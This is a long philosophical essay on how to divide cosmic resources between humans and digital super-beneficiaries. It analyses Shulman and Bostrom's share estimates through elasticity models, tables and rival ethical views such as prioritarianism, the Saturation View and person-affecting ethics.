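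In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom suggested that people could use vast resources to expand their mental capacities and prolong their subjective lives indefinitely, perhaps to billions of years. He wrote that it was "by no means clear" that the gains would fall sharply above some level. The Arb Research critic notes that this points in the opposite direction from the human estimate, but finds no clear inconsistency because Bostrom is tentative in both places.

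That is fair, but the two possibilities are awkward to combine. Suppose there is a 90% chance that human gains level off, so that policies A and C both give a person 100 units of benefit. There is a 10% chance that gains are proportional to resources, so that C gives 100 units and A gives a million. Policy C is then 100% as good as A in the first case and 0.01% as good in the second, and the average of these percentages, weighted by their chances, is about 90%. But the *expected* benefit is 100 units under policy C and 100,090 under policy A, so by that measure C is only 0.1% as good. (This requires a common scale for both possibilities, which someone could dispute.)

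Moorhouse and MacAskill list several self-interested preferences that could be linear in resources. For example, someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

A person could get more subjective time by running faster or by lasting longer. Running thousands of times faster would require uploading, which means transferring a human mind to a computer, and speed has limits. Even if running a million times faster took a trillion brains' worth of compute, policy C would provide plenty, so the extra resources in policy A would do little to increase speed. But if people can store energy, 10,000 times as much could keep the same mind running about 10,000 times as long, unless something else ended its life first.

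Later years of life might be worth less than earlier ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that boredom and tolerance reduce how much people enjoy repeated pleasures. Technology might remove these limits, but they warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy personal identity or other things that people value about their nature. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) includes models in which each additional quality-adjusted year of life adds less utility than the one before.

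Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a person who values 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Copies avoid the limit on speed, but Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is a new person, its happiness isn't the original's, although the original may still want it to exist. A copy is also a digital mind, so the parties to a compromise would have to decide whether to run it on the human share or on the other 99.99%.

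People who dislike uploading could have a similar preference for descendants. Bostrom's more conservative calculation allows ten billion biological humans around each star. Policy A would then leave room for 10²³ people in the supercluster, and policy C for 10¹⁹. Someone who valued humanity in proportion to its numbers would find policy C only 0.01% as good as policy A, even though it would allow about a billion times the present population.

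People might also value sheer quantity. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who collects galaxies, or who wants ever more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else. A collector loses 99.99% of the collection under policy C. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention positional goods, such as having more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Unless humans compare themselves with digital minds, a desire for rank gives them less reason to mind policy C, because if every human's resources shrink ten-thousandfold, whoever had the most still has the most.

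Even a weak linear preference can determine how a rich person spends most of their money. In one model in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), people have steeply diminishing returns from "basics", such as food, shelter and luxuries, and constant returns from simulations of themselves. If we ignore a shared good that they barely value, a person who spends *x* dollars on basics and *y* on simulations has a utility of √*x* + 0.025*y*. After the first $400, another dollar of basics adds less utility than the 0.025 from a dollar of simulations, so the person spends the rest on simulations. Forethought expects anyone who becomes extremely wealthy and has any linear preferences to behave similarly.

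Shulman and Bostrom's reason for the human estimate can also be used to argue against it. Suppose a person's benefit from *r* units of resources is 100*r*/(*r* + 1) + *r*/1,000,000. The first term stays below 100, and the second represents a very weak linear preference.

| Resources per person under policy A | Benefit under A | Benefit under C | C compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 100 | 50 | 50% |
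| 10⁶ | 101 | 99 | 98% |
| 10⁸ | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10,100 | 101 | 1% |
| 10¹² | 1,000,100 | 200 | 0.02% |

Greater wealth at first narrows the gap between policy C and policy A, because a ten-thousandth share becomes enough to satisfy the wants that level off. After that, more wealth widens the gap, because only the linear preference is left to satisfy. Forethought is very unsure whether people will have linear preferences. It also considers people whose wants stop completely at some threshold, for whom policy C could be as good as policy A.

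### A conflict with the welfare claim

Accepting the welfare claim makes it harder to dismiss linear gains for humans. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that enhanced or uploaded humans could have some of the advantages they expect digital minds to have. Suppose that digital welfare is proportional to compute because each mind's welfare is proportional to its own compute, perhaps because it can always use more to live longer. This would make the utilitarian estimate true. But an uploaded human is also a digital mind, so policy C would give them 0.01% of the welfare they could have had under policy A, and the human estimate would be false.

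There is no conflict if the welfare claim is based on the replication argument instead. Each mind's welfare can then level off while total welfare keeps rising with the number of minds. If the number of humans is fixed, their total welfare would level off too.

But each mind's welfare has to level off sharply as its compute grows. In the earlier example, a mind with *x* units of compute had √(*x* − 100) units of welfare, and a fixed population of very rich uploaded humans with that curve would lose about 99% of its welfare under policy C. Suppose instead that each mind's welfare is 10 × (1 − 100/*x*), so that it still needs 100 units to run but can never have more than 10 units of welfare. The most efficient digital minds then use 200 units each and have 5 units of welfare, and their total welfare is proportional to their compute. If each human has a billion units under policy A and 100,000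 under policy C, their welfare is almost exactly 10 under A and 9.99 under C, so both of Shulman and Bostrom's estimates hold.

This solution allows for growth in the number of digital minds but not in the number of humans. If humans used additional resources to have more children or make more copies of themselves, the replication argument would apply to them too, and total human welfare would be roughly proportional to the human share. Anyone who defends the human estimate this way must therefore be counting benefits to a fixed group of people, while measuring digital welfare as the total across however many minds there are.

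### What it means for a small share to be enough

One reply is that most humans may not want to be uploaded, feel any need for copies, or have any use for a second galaxy. These attitudes support the human estimate, which concerns what is desirable from an ordinary human perspective. They matter less if the question is how much welfare humans could have. A hedonist would say that someone who turns down ten thousand times as much bliss is missing out, even if they don't want it.

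People's attitudes may also differ. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that some people might stay basically human while others upload themselves and take on a million different forms. Policy C could then be 99% as good as policy A for the first group and 0.01% as good for some of the second. People who want different things might trade, but no single percentage would describe how well humans in general had done.

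A small share could also be "enough" in a weaker sense. Suppose a person would live for a billion happy years under policy C and ten trillion under policy A, and values every year equally. A billion happy years is enough for a flourishing life by any ordinary standard, yet policy C is 0.01% as good for them as policy A. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure moral value. If we measure this person's welfare the same way, they would choose a 1% chance of policy A and a 99% chance of extinction over a guarantee of policy C.

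Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 90% relies on the stronger sense, but their broader hope that humans and digital minds could both do very well requires only the weaker one. Ensuring that everyone has a flourishing life would address the worry that digital minds will leave humans destitute, even if human gains never level off. But people with linear preferences could flourish and still think it worth risking everything for a larger share.

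## What is lost when digital minds get less than everything

The moral value lost under policy C depends on both how compute translates into welfare and how welfare translates into value. A simple rule combines the two, but the result is a percentage of value, which is harder to interpret than a percentage of resources.

### What "99.99% as good" presupposes

A percentage makes sense only if zero means none of the quantity being measured. A day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as a day at 10, because zero Celsius is the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same days are at 68 and 50 degrees.

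The choice of zero can matter just as much for moral value. Suppose digital minds would have 1,000 units of welfare under policy B and 999.9 under policy C, while animals and aliens elsewhere have −990 units whatever happens. Policy C is 0.1 units worse than policy B wherever zero is set. If a universe without any welfare counts as zero, the totals are 10 and 9.9, so policy C is only 99% as good as policy B. If extinction counts as zero, the welfare elsewhere cancels out and policy C is 99.99% as good.

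Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of zero, and the figures below use the same zero point. They define extinction as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor. A future with flourishing digital minds and no humans, which policy B might lead to, therefore doesn't count as extinction.

A zero point is not enough to determine how much better one outcome is than another. Someone who values outcomes at the square root of total welfare ranks any two certain outcomes exactly as a total utilitarian does, but disagrees about the size of the difference between them. This disagreement shows up in how they rank gambles. In the technical notes to Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that a consistent ranking of gambles fixes a value scale except for its zero and its unit. Choosing values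 for two outcomes sets both. If extinction is 0 and policy B is 1, the utilitarian estimate means that policy C for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction and policy B otherwise.

This method assumes that any two futures can be compared, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a very substantive assumption. It fails under Hong's group prioritarianism, which treats outcomes with different groups as incomparable. On that view, if policy B leaves no humans, the value of policy C can't be expressed as a percentage of the value of policy B.

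Welfare is also hard to compare between minds. A commenter on *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* thinks one brain's pain could be more intense than another's without any fact about how many times more intense. It would then be hard to say what fraction of its welfare a society loses when it replaces minds of one design with minds of another. The utilitarian estimate can mostly avoid this problem. If policy C just means one fewer digital mind in every ten thousand, and they all have equally good lives, 99.99% of digital welfare remains however good each life is.

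### The elasticity rule

Let *h* be the human share of resources, so that digital minds have the remaining 1 − *h*. Let *a* be the elasticity of welfare with respect to compute, and *b* the elasticity of value with respect to welfare, both measured at the point where digital minds have everything. If their compute falls by a small percentage, their welfare falls by *a* times that percentage, and value falls by *b* times the fall in welfare. So

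fraction of value lost ≈ *a* × *b* × *h*.

This is the chain rule of calculus in percentage form. The elasticity of value with respect to compute is (*dV*/*dc*) × (*c*/*V*), which equals

[(*dV*/*dW*) × (*W*/*V*)] × [(*dW*/*dc*) × (*c*/*W*)]

because the terms in *W* cancel. The first bracket is *b* and the second is *a*.

Elasticities can change along a curve. Teaching notes from the University of Warwick use the chain rule to find the elasticity of *e*^(2*x*²). The inner function, 2*x*², has an elasticity of 2 everywhere, and the outer exponential has an elasticity of 2*x*², so the elasticity of the whole function is their product, 4*x*², which grows with *x*. When the human share is small, only the elasticities near full resources matter, but when it is large, so do those across the rest of the range that digital minds give up.

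If both elasticities are constant, the fraction of value that remains is exactly (1 − *h*)^(*ab*). The first four rows of this table use that formula. In the last row, welfare is proportional to compute, but value levels off according to *V* = *W*/(*W* + *K*), where *K* is the welfare at which value reaches half its ceiling. Full resources yield welfare of 1,000*K*.

| How welfare and value grow | *a* × *b* at full resources | Value kept if humans get 0.01% | If humans get 10% | If humans get 50% |
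|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 1 | 99.99% | 90% | 50% |
| Welfare linear, value its square root | ½ | 99.995% | 94.9% | 70.7% |
| Welfare the square of compute, value linear | 2 | 99.98% | 81% | 25% |
| Welfare the square of compute, value its square root | 1 | 99.99% | 90% | 50% |
| Welfare linear, value levels off | About 0.001 | 99.99999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The approximate rule is accurate in the first column of percentages but inaccurate in the last. When humans get half, it predicts a 25% loss in the second row, where the true loss is 29.3%, and a 100% loss in the third, where the true loss is 75%.

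The table also leaves out the humans' welfare. If both claims hold and digital minds are *r* times as efficient as humans at producing welfare, the net loss is *h* × (1 − 1/*r*). With *r* = 2, the net loss under policy C would be 0.005% instead of 0.01%. With *r* = 1,000, the correction is too small to matter, and super-beneficiaries might be far more efficient than that.

### Small shares and large shares

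Policy C, which gives humans a 0.01% share, loses little of the value in every row of the table. If the elasticity of value with respect to compute is constant, it would have to be about 100 for policy C to lose even 1% of the value. Doubling the compute would then multiply the value by about 10³⁰.

Sceptics about the utilitarian estimate usually suspect diminishing returns in one of its two steps. But if value overall has diminishing returns in compute, policy C loses less value than Shulman and Bostrom estimated. When each further unit of compute adds no more value than the one before, the last 0.01% of the compute can't provide more than 0.01% of the value. Only someone who suspects increasing returns has a reason to think the estimate is too optimistic.

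In the fourth row, the loss is the same as in the first at every human share, although both claims are false there. The welfare claim and the value claim together make value linear in resources, but neither is necessary for that. Policy C can lose little value even if the two departures from linearity don't cancel exactly. Exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, since one departure depends on how minds work and the other on ethics.

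When humans get half of everything, the value remaining ranges from 25% to 99.9% across the rows. Diminishing returns keep the loss from a large human share small only if they are very steep. The square root is fairly steep, yet it still implies a loss of 29%. To lose only 10% of the value when humans get half the resources, a constant elasticity would have to be about 0.15. In the last row, where value is already close to its ceiling, giving humans half loses about 0.1% of the value, and giving them 99% loses only about 9%.

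Welfare, rather than value, could level off. Suppose that a mind with *x* units of compute has 10 × (1 − 100/*x*) units of welfare, as on the earlier curve, and that a law fixes the digital population at 100 minds with 100,000 units of compute each. If humans take half the compute, each mind's welfare falls from 9.99 to 9.98, again a loss of about 0.1%.

But this depends on the law, because if builders are free to create more minds, the replication argument implies that taking away half the compute removes at least half of the maximum welfare digital minds could have had. Anyone who thinks humans could keep half the universe with little moral loss must then rely on the value step. For that step to work, value must have a ceiling low enough for digital minds to approach with their half, and welfare elsewhere in the universe must not make value nearly linear.

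### What could make a small share expensive

Policy C would lose everything of value if all of it depended on a single project that needed at least 99.995% of all compute. The elasticity rule would not predict this loss, because value would jump at that threshold instead of changing smoothly. A threshold for each mind would not have this effect, since policy C would just mean slightly fewer minds above it. For policy C to lose everything, the threshold has to apply to digital society as a whole and fall within the last 0.01% of the resources.

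If someone knows that there is such a threshold but thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between none of the resources and all of them, the chance that policy C falls short is 0.01%. The *expected* loss is then also 0.01%, the same as if both claims were true.

Another possibility is that every overlapping subsystem of a mind counts separately, so that welfare grows exponentially with the mind's size. Suppose a single mind with a million parts used all available compute and would stay conscious after losing any 3% of its parts. Policy C would take away 100 parts, which on this way of counting would reduce the mind's welfare by a factor of about 700,000.

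Moorhouse and MacAskill dismiss views on which value grows faster than resources as very implausible. They call such views "ultra-fanatical" because they imply that a high risk of extinction is worth taking for a chance of settling space slightly faster. The label fits the steepest curves. With an elasticity of 100, 1% more resources would multiply value by 2.7, which would be worth a 63% risk of extinction. With an elasticity of 2, as in the third row of the table, the same 1% would be worth a risk of just under 2%. The objection is therefore weak against mildly increasing returns, but those don't threaten policy C anyway.

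The most realistic danger is probably that a small human share could slow later growth. Suppose a civilisation begins with one star and would grow exponentially to 10²² stars by some fixed date, but the human share lowers its growth rate by the same percentage. With a share of 0.01%, it reaches about 99.5% of that size by then, a loss fifty times as large as the utilitarian estimate implies. With a share of 10%, it reaches 0.6%.

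This example exaggerates the problem by assuming a fixed date. If growth can continue until the civilisation has settled every star within reach, slower growth only causes a delay. With a human share of 0.01%, growth that would have taken a thousand years would take about five weeks longer. Delay does mean losing some resources. Bostrom points out that stars are already burning through energy that nobody uses. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) also explains that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for anything from Earth ever to catch them. But these losses build up over billions of years, and five weeks would hardly add to them.

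A five-week delay could matter in a race. Forethought notes that solar systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first wave of the fastest probes could permanently control almost everything. If a rival with worse aims were about to launch, digital minds could lose nearly all of their resources because of a slight delay.

It also matters which resources humans get. Our solar system is a negligible part of 10²² stars, but every journey to the others has to begin here. If humans owned it and refused to let anyone leave, digital minds would lose almost everything, even though the human share was far smaller than 0.01%. Shares can change over time. Forethought observes that people who care more about the future save more, so they may eventually control most of the world's wealth. If the human share began at 0.01% and grew 1% a year faster than the digital share, the two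 would be equal in a little over 900 years. The utilitarian estimate concerns the share digital minds end up with, which dividing today's resources doesn't guarantee.

Finally, humans might do something terrible with their share. If value is additive, the damage is limited. Even if humans produced suffering as efficiently as digital minds produce happiness, policy C would lose only 0.02% of the value. But some bounded views count goods and bads separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if such a view treats goods and bads symmetrically, and one flourishing solar system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, then one part in 10²² of bads is enough to spoil a future that fills the reachable universe. Humans would have about 10¹⁸ stars under policy C, so a single solar system's worth of suffering among them could cancel about half the value of everything else. (The same amount of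 suffering among the digital minds would do as much harm, so this is a reason to worry about how everyone uses their share.)

### Two million galaxies

Even a small fraction of the reachable universe is very large. If there are 20 billion galaxies within reach, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say, 0.01% of them is two million galaxies. On the view that value is linear in resources, policy C loses two million times as much value as an ideal society could create by filling the Milky Way.

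In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a much smaller reserve. He imagined a superintelligent AI that could turn the accessible universe into whatever produces the most pleasure, and suggested setting aside only the Milky Way for humans and animals. The AI could still achieve a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". Bostrom thought someone could prefer this option while placing great weight on morality.

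Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He imagines Bostrom writing the final piece of the AI's code and choosing between the two futures. The decision affects only the Milky Way, so Haggstrom thinks that what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant to whether Bostrom chooses rightly. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ who would be even happier. On the moral theory in question, that would be a far greater wrong than any committed on Earth. To Haggstrom, pointing to the other galaxies seems as misguided as justifying a murder on the grounds that more than 7 billion people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and might be tempted by the argument about fractions himself, but he thinks giving in to it is inconsistent with taking morality so seriously.

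Policy C would give humans two million times as many galaxies as Bostrom's reserve would, so if Haggstrom is right, the objection is much stronger against Policy C.

Haggstrom's reasoning is sound if the value claim is true, because happiness in other galaxies then does nothing to make up for its absence in this one. If value levels off, the other galaxies do matter. On the curve in the last row of the table, two million galaxies of digital minds would be worth about 900,000 times as much if they were the only ones as they would be if added to nearly 20 billion others. Someone who accepts that curve can say that policy C loses very little in absolute terms as well as in percentage terms. The percentage is therefore least reassuring to total utilitarians, even though Shulman and Bostrom calculated it for them.

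Fractions also depend on facts that seem to have no moral relevance. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. The Milky Way would have seemed to be nearly everything before this discovery and became a tiny fraction of the whole after it, although the number of happy lives the galaxy could support had not changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example to argue against comparing moral theories by assigning the best possible future the same value under each. It is an equal problem for anyone who thinks a loss is unimportant because it is a small fraction of the whole.

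The fraction is still useful to a total utilitarian, however. Haggstrom's programmer can have either future for certain, so a total utilitarian in that position should choose the larger total, whatever the percentages. But in practice, insisting on everything may increase the chance of ending up with nothing. If holding out for policy B added a 0.02% risk of extinction, the expected loss would be four million galaxies, twice as many as policy C gives to humans.

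## How the best division changes when only one claim holds

The fraction of value a division gives up doesn't determine whether that division is best. Shulman and Bostrom note that under simple utilitarianism, humans should transfer everything to super-beneficiaries.

The welfare claim and the value claim don't imply this by themselves. Together they determine how much value is lost when digital minds get less, but the best division also depends on what humans would gain from the same resources.

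### A model of the division

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *h* be the human share of all resources, and let one unit of welfare be the most that the existing human population could ever have. Human welfare is

*H* = *h*/(*h* + *s*), with *s* = 0.0001/9.

This curve gives humans 90% of their maximum when they have 0.01% of resources, which matches the human estimate for policy C. Digital welfare is

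*D* = *M*(1 − *h*),

where *M* is the welfare that digital minds would have with everything.

If both claims hold, the best division is the one with the largest total, *H* + *D*. If *M* is 1,000,000, giving humans the first millionth of all resources adds about 0.08 units to their welfare and takes 1 unit from digital minds. Later transfers of the same size add even less to human welfare, because the human curve is steepest at the start, where its slope is 1/*s* = 90,000. Since *M* is larger than 90,000, the best human share is zero.

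If *M* is only 1,000, the first millionth costs digital minds just 0.001 units, so the transfer is well worth making. Transfers should continue until the gain to humans matches the loss to digital minds:

*s*/(*h* + *s*)² = *M*, so *h* = √(*s*/*M*) − *s* ≈ 0.0094%.

Humans then have about 89% of their maximum welfare. A total utilitarian would even prefer policy C to policy B, because total welfare is 1,000.8 under C and 1,000 under B.

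So linearity alone does not imply that humans should get nothing. In both cases, digital minds with all the resources would have vastly more welfare than humans ever could. But the best human share is zero only if digital minds also gain more welfare per unit of resources than humans do from their first food, shelter and medicine, when humans are most efficient.

Greater wealth doesn't change the best absolute amount of resources for humans. If total resources grow tenfold, *M* also grows tenfold, but humans need only a tenth of their former share to live equally well. When *M* starts at 1,000, the best human share falls to about 0.00094%, and all the additional resources go to digital minds.

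### Diminishing value of the total

Suppose that only the welfare claim holds, because value is a function of total welfare, *f*(*H* + *D*), that rises more slowly as the total grows. The best human share is the same as when both claims hold. Since *f* still increases, the division that produces the most total welfare also has the most value.

If *M* is 1,000,000, for example, total welfare is 1,000,000 under policy B and 999,900.9 under policy C. If value is the natural logarithm of total welfare, the value is 13.81551 under B and 13.81541 under C. B is still better, and the best human share is still zero. Welfare elsewhere in the universe doesn't change the ranking, because adding the same amount to both totals leaves the larger one larger. The curve can affect the ranking only when the outcomes are uncertain.

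Someone who hopes that a ceiling on value would justify a share for humans will therefore be disappointed if value only approaches the ceiling. It would have to stop rising altogether. If welfare beyond 500,000 units added no value, humans could have any share up to about half without making the outcome worse. (Bounded views that apply separate curves to goods and bads can also change the ranking, because value then depends on more than the total.)

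Variable-value views could imply an even smaller human share. Hong points out that once there are enough happy super-beneficiaries, adding humans would make things worse on such a view, even if the humans used no resources. Extra people would add very little value by then, and humans would lower the average.

### Diminishing value within each group

Humans do get a share when the curve applies to each group's welfare separately, as it does in Hong's group prioritarianism. If value is log *H* + log *D*, the best human share is about 0.33%, which gives humans 99.7% of their maximum welfare. The efficiency of digital minds does not affect this result, because log *D* is log *M* + log(1 − *h*), and log *M* is the same for every division.

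A square root gives less weight to the smaller group. When *M* is 1,000,000, the division that maximises √*H* + √*D* gives humans about 0.0097%, very close to the share in policy C.

Hong also arrives at a human share of 0.01%, using a different calculation. He assumes that human welfare is proportional to resources and that super-beneficiaries are a fixed number of times as efficient. If the value of each group's welfare is its square root, the best ratio of digital to human resources equals the ratio of their efficiencies. Humans should then get about 0.1% if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient, and about 0.01% if they are 10,000 times as efficient. Hong finds the match with Shulman and Bostrom striking, but it depends on choosing the square root and the 10,000 figure.

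With a logarithm, Hong's calculation gives humans half of everything, compared with 0.33% in the model above. Both use the same ethical formula, so the whole difference comes from how quickly human gains level off.

Ordinary prioritarianism offers humans less protection than group prioritarianism does. It gives a hungry human priority over a blissful digital mind that wants a slightly larger computer, but it still favours replacing humans with new super-beneficiaries, as in Hong's series of swaps.

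Hong's rule that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable also excludes fewer comparisons than it may seem to. Humanity already exists, so a future in which super-beneficiaries replace it still contains the human group. We can compare that future with one in which both groups survive, and group prioritarianism ranks replacement lower if the curve bends enough. We can't compare either future with one in which nobody ever creates super-beneficiaries.

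### Diminishing value within each kind of experience

On the Saturation View in Forethought's draft, what matters is how abundant similar experiences already are, and group membership does not matter in itself.

Suppose that, in the model, human experiences occupy one region of the landscape and digital minds spread their welfare evenly over some number of other regions. A region containing *x* units of welfare has a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), and *M* is 1,000,000.

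| Regions that digital minds occupy | Best human share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

When all digital minds are alike, a small part of the resources nearly fills their region, so most of the rest might as well go to humans. But a human share of 0.33% already achieves more than 99.9% of the greatest possible value, so humans have almost nothing to gain from a larger share.

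With a million regions, digital minds can spread out so widely that their welfare keeps most of its importance. Because they are also more efficient than humans, the best division gives humans nothing. The full theory is closer to this last case, since by default value stays nearly linear until there are extremely many near-duplicates.

The Saturation View also gives a reason to preserve human *kinds* of experience, which is different from preserving humans. If an uploaded mind could experience swimming in a cold lake with a thousandth of the resources a biological swimmer needs, the upload would be the more efficient way to fill that region. Humans would need resources of their own only if some valuable experiences were impossible without human bodies, or took fewer resources with them.

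### Diminishing digital welfare

Suppose instead that only the value claim holds. A law might fix the number of digital minds, for instance, so that their welfare levels off as they get more compute. Let *c* = 1 − *h* be their share, and let

*D* = *M* × *c*/(*c* + 0.001), with *M* = 1,000,000.

The best human share is now about 0.0094%, which gives humans about 89% of their maximum welfare. Digital minds still have more than a million times as much welfare as humans, but the last 0.01% of resources adds only about 0.1 units to their welfare, while the same resources would give humans 0.9 units.

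This is almost the same division as when both claims held and *M* was 1,000, because the last 0.01% was worth 0.1 units to digital minds in that case too. Only what digital minds gain from the resources in question matters, not their total welfare.

| Assumptions | Best human share | Human welfare as a percentage of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims, *M* = 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both claims, *M* = 1,000 | 0.0094% | 89% |
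| Only the welfare claim, any increasing curve on the total, *M* = 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the welfare claim, square root of each group's welfare, *M* = 1,000,000 | 0.0097% | 90% |
| Only the welfare claim, logarithm of each group's welfare | 0.33% | 99.7% |
| Only the value claim, *M* = 1,000,000 | 0.0094% | 89% |

The human share is small in every row because human welfare levels off early. Once humans have 10% of all resources, another 1% would raise their welfare by only about 0.001% of its maximum. Almost any use that digital minds could make of that 1% would add more value. The best human share can be large only if digital minds have even less to gain, as when they are all alike, or if human gains don't level off, as in Hong's even split.

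Bostrom and Shulman nevertheless suggest there is a plausible case for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction of resources, for example 10%. They consider this the weakest of three cases for a minimum, after the cases for giving everyone at least a fantastically good life and for giving everyone a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For ten billion people, a quadrillionth each adds up to 0.001%, which gives humans about 47% of their maximum in the model. A 10% share is far above the best human share in every row of the table, so anyone who defends it must either expect human gains to continue much further or think humans have a claim to more than the best outcome would give them.

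### What individuals lose

Unlike a claim, which belongs to someone, moral value is a property of whole outcomes. If the human share in the model with *M* at 1,000,000 rises from 0.01% to the 0.33% that maximises log *H* + log *D*, humans gain about 0.1 units of welfare and digital minds lose about 3,200. The formula ranks this as an improvement, although the loss is more than 30,000 times as large as the gain.

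If the digital minds don't exist yet, nobody loses those 3,200 units of welfare. If they already exist, the loss falls on them. They might all run for 0.32% less time, or the authorities might shut down one mind in every 310. A mind that is shut down loses just as much even if the other 309 are happy.

Diminishing moral value doesn't imply that anyone's welfare matters less to them. In his responses to comments on the draft, MacAskill says only that near-duplicates add less and less *impersonal* value. The trillionth copy of a happy mind has as much welfare as the first and as much reason to object to being destroyed.

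A commenter on Forethought's newsletter gives an extreme example. If good and bad experiences both saturate, it could be an improvement to take infinitely many people out of eternal bliss and torment them forever so that one person can eat an M&M. This requires only that other people have already saturated those kinds of bliss and torment. The draft includes a version of the theory in which further experiences in a saturated region still make an infinitesimal difference, but the pleasure of eating the M&M would still outweigh the lost bliss and added torment.

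Someone could accept the Saturation View as a theory of which outcomes are better and still deny that this would justify the torture, because rights might forbid the act even if its outcome were slightly better. But then the theory alone would not determine how to treat digital minds that already exist, even if it correctly describes which population would be best to create.

MacAskill faces a milder conflict of the same kind. If the theory applied to whole lives, it could recommend helping people with very unusual lives over people with common ones, even when the people with common lives are worse off and would gain more. This is a major reason he prefers to apply it to experiences. People with rare lives probably share most of their experiences with everyone else, so the problem shrinks, although the theory would still favor anyone whose experiences are very unusual.

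An older objection to total utilitarianism is that it treats each person's interests as interchangeable means to a larger sum. Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that some versions of utilitarianism do this but that a natural and compelling version does not. He thinks the problem lies in how utilitarians understand value, not in the instruction to maximise it. For example, a utilitarian could say that when a hundred digital minds replace one human, the human's loss is real and should be regretted as more than a subtraction from the total, even though greater gains outweigh it. This describes what is at stake more accurately, but it doesn't change the best division.

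### Existing and merely possible minds

The difference between taking resources from someone and never creating that person could justify a large human share with little loss to anyone. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." If we have duties only to people who exist, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we may have a duty not to create them if they would harm us.

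The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued along similar lines against creating "posthumans", beings with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being than humans. In his view, posthumans would have a dominant claim to scarce resources once they existed, so humans have a reason to prevent their creation. People who value new good lives would reply that refusing to create super-beneficiaries would waste most of the value of the future.

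Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict form of Narveson's view also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Hong uses a version of an example from Parfit to show why. The present generation can conserve its environment or exploit it, and the choice affects who is born later:

| Choice | Present people | Future population A | Future population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | Never exists | 100 |
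| Exploit | 110 | 50 | Never exists |

Exploitation seems wrong, even though it makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. Similarly, humans could take most of the nearby stars and later create digital minds with mediocre lives, none of whom would have existed if humans had been less greedy.

The Arb Research critic, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, thinks that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the view that an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off with the view that creating a happy person is neutral. Someone could reject the first view because of climate change and still hold the second.

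But neutrality is hard to state consistently. Hong imagines a super-beneficiary called Super Siri. Suppose that a world with her is exactly as good as an otherwise identical world without her. A third world, in which she has a hundred times as much welfare, is better than the first, so it must also be better than the world without her. Yet nobody in the third world is better off than they would have been in the world without her. To avoid this, someone who thinks that creating Siri is neutral can say that worlds with and without her are incomparable. But then there may be no best division when the choice affects who will exist.

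A more moderate view gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. If existing humans count ten times as much as possible digital minds, the human curve's initial slope rises from 90,000 to 900,000. With *M* at 1,000,000, that is still too low for humans to get anything. If they count a hundred times as much, the best human share is about 0.0022%, which gives humans 67% of their maximum. At a thousand times, the best share is 0.0094%.

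Giving existing people extra weight also stops favouring humans once digital minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom therefore distinguish finding a compromise attractive in advance from being permitted to enforce it later against minds that can object. Limiting how many minds anyone creates avoids some of that conflict. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs. Similar rules could apply to digital minds.

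### Fair shares

Different standards of fairness between existing minds lead to different divisions. Suppose *M* is 1,000,000 because there are a million times as many digital minds as humans, and each would live as well with full resources as a human possibly could. Equal resources for the two groups would give humans 50%. Equal *total* welfare would give humans about 99.9999%, since digital minds need so little to match them. Equal welfare for each individual would give humans about 0.33%.

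Shulman and Bostrom show how giving everyone an equal income could be disastrous. Suppose ten humans need 10 units of income each, a thousand digital minds need 0.1 each, and the state has 200 units to distribute. Equal payments would give everyone about 0.2 units, twice what a digital mind needs but a fiftieth of what a human needs.

The Arb Research critic replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people consider this unfair. In the example, paying according to need would use exactly 200 units and keep everyone alive. But if the digital population doubled, needs would rise to 300 units and no division could keep everyone alive. The reply therefore works only if something limits the number of digital minds.

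Humans might claim priority as members of their own community, much as states spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. They add that an AI adviser or assistant could be socially closer to us than a human stranger on another continent, so this argument might not favour all humans over all digital minds.

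### Rights and consent

Many deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, deny that anyone must give everything to whoever would gain most. They think that giving away that much of one's own property is admirable but optional, and that taking other people's property is wrong. This view could protect a human share of any size if humans had a just claim to it, but existing property rights are a weak basis for claiming galaxies that nobody has reached.

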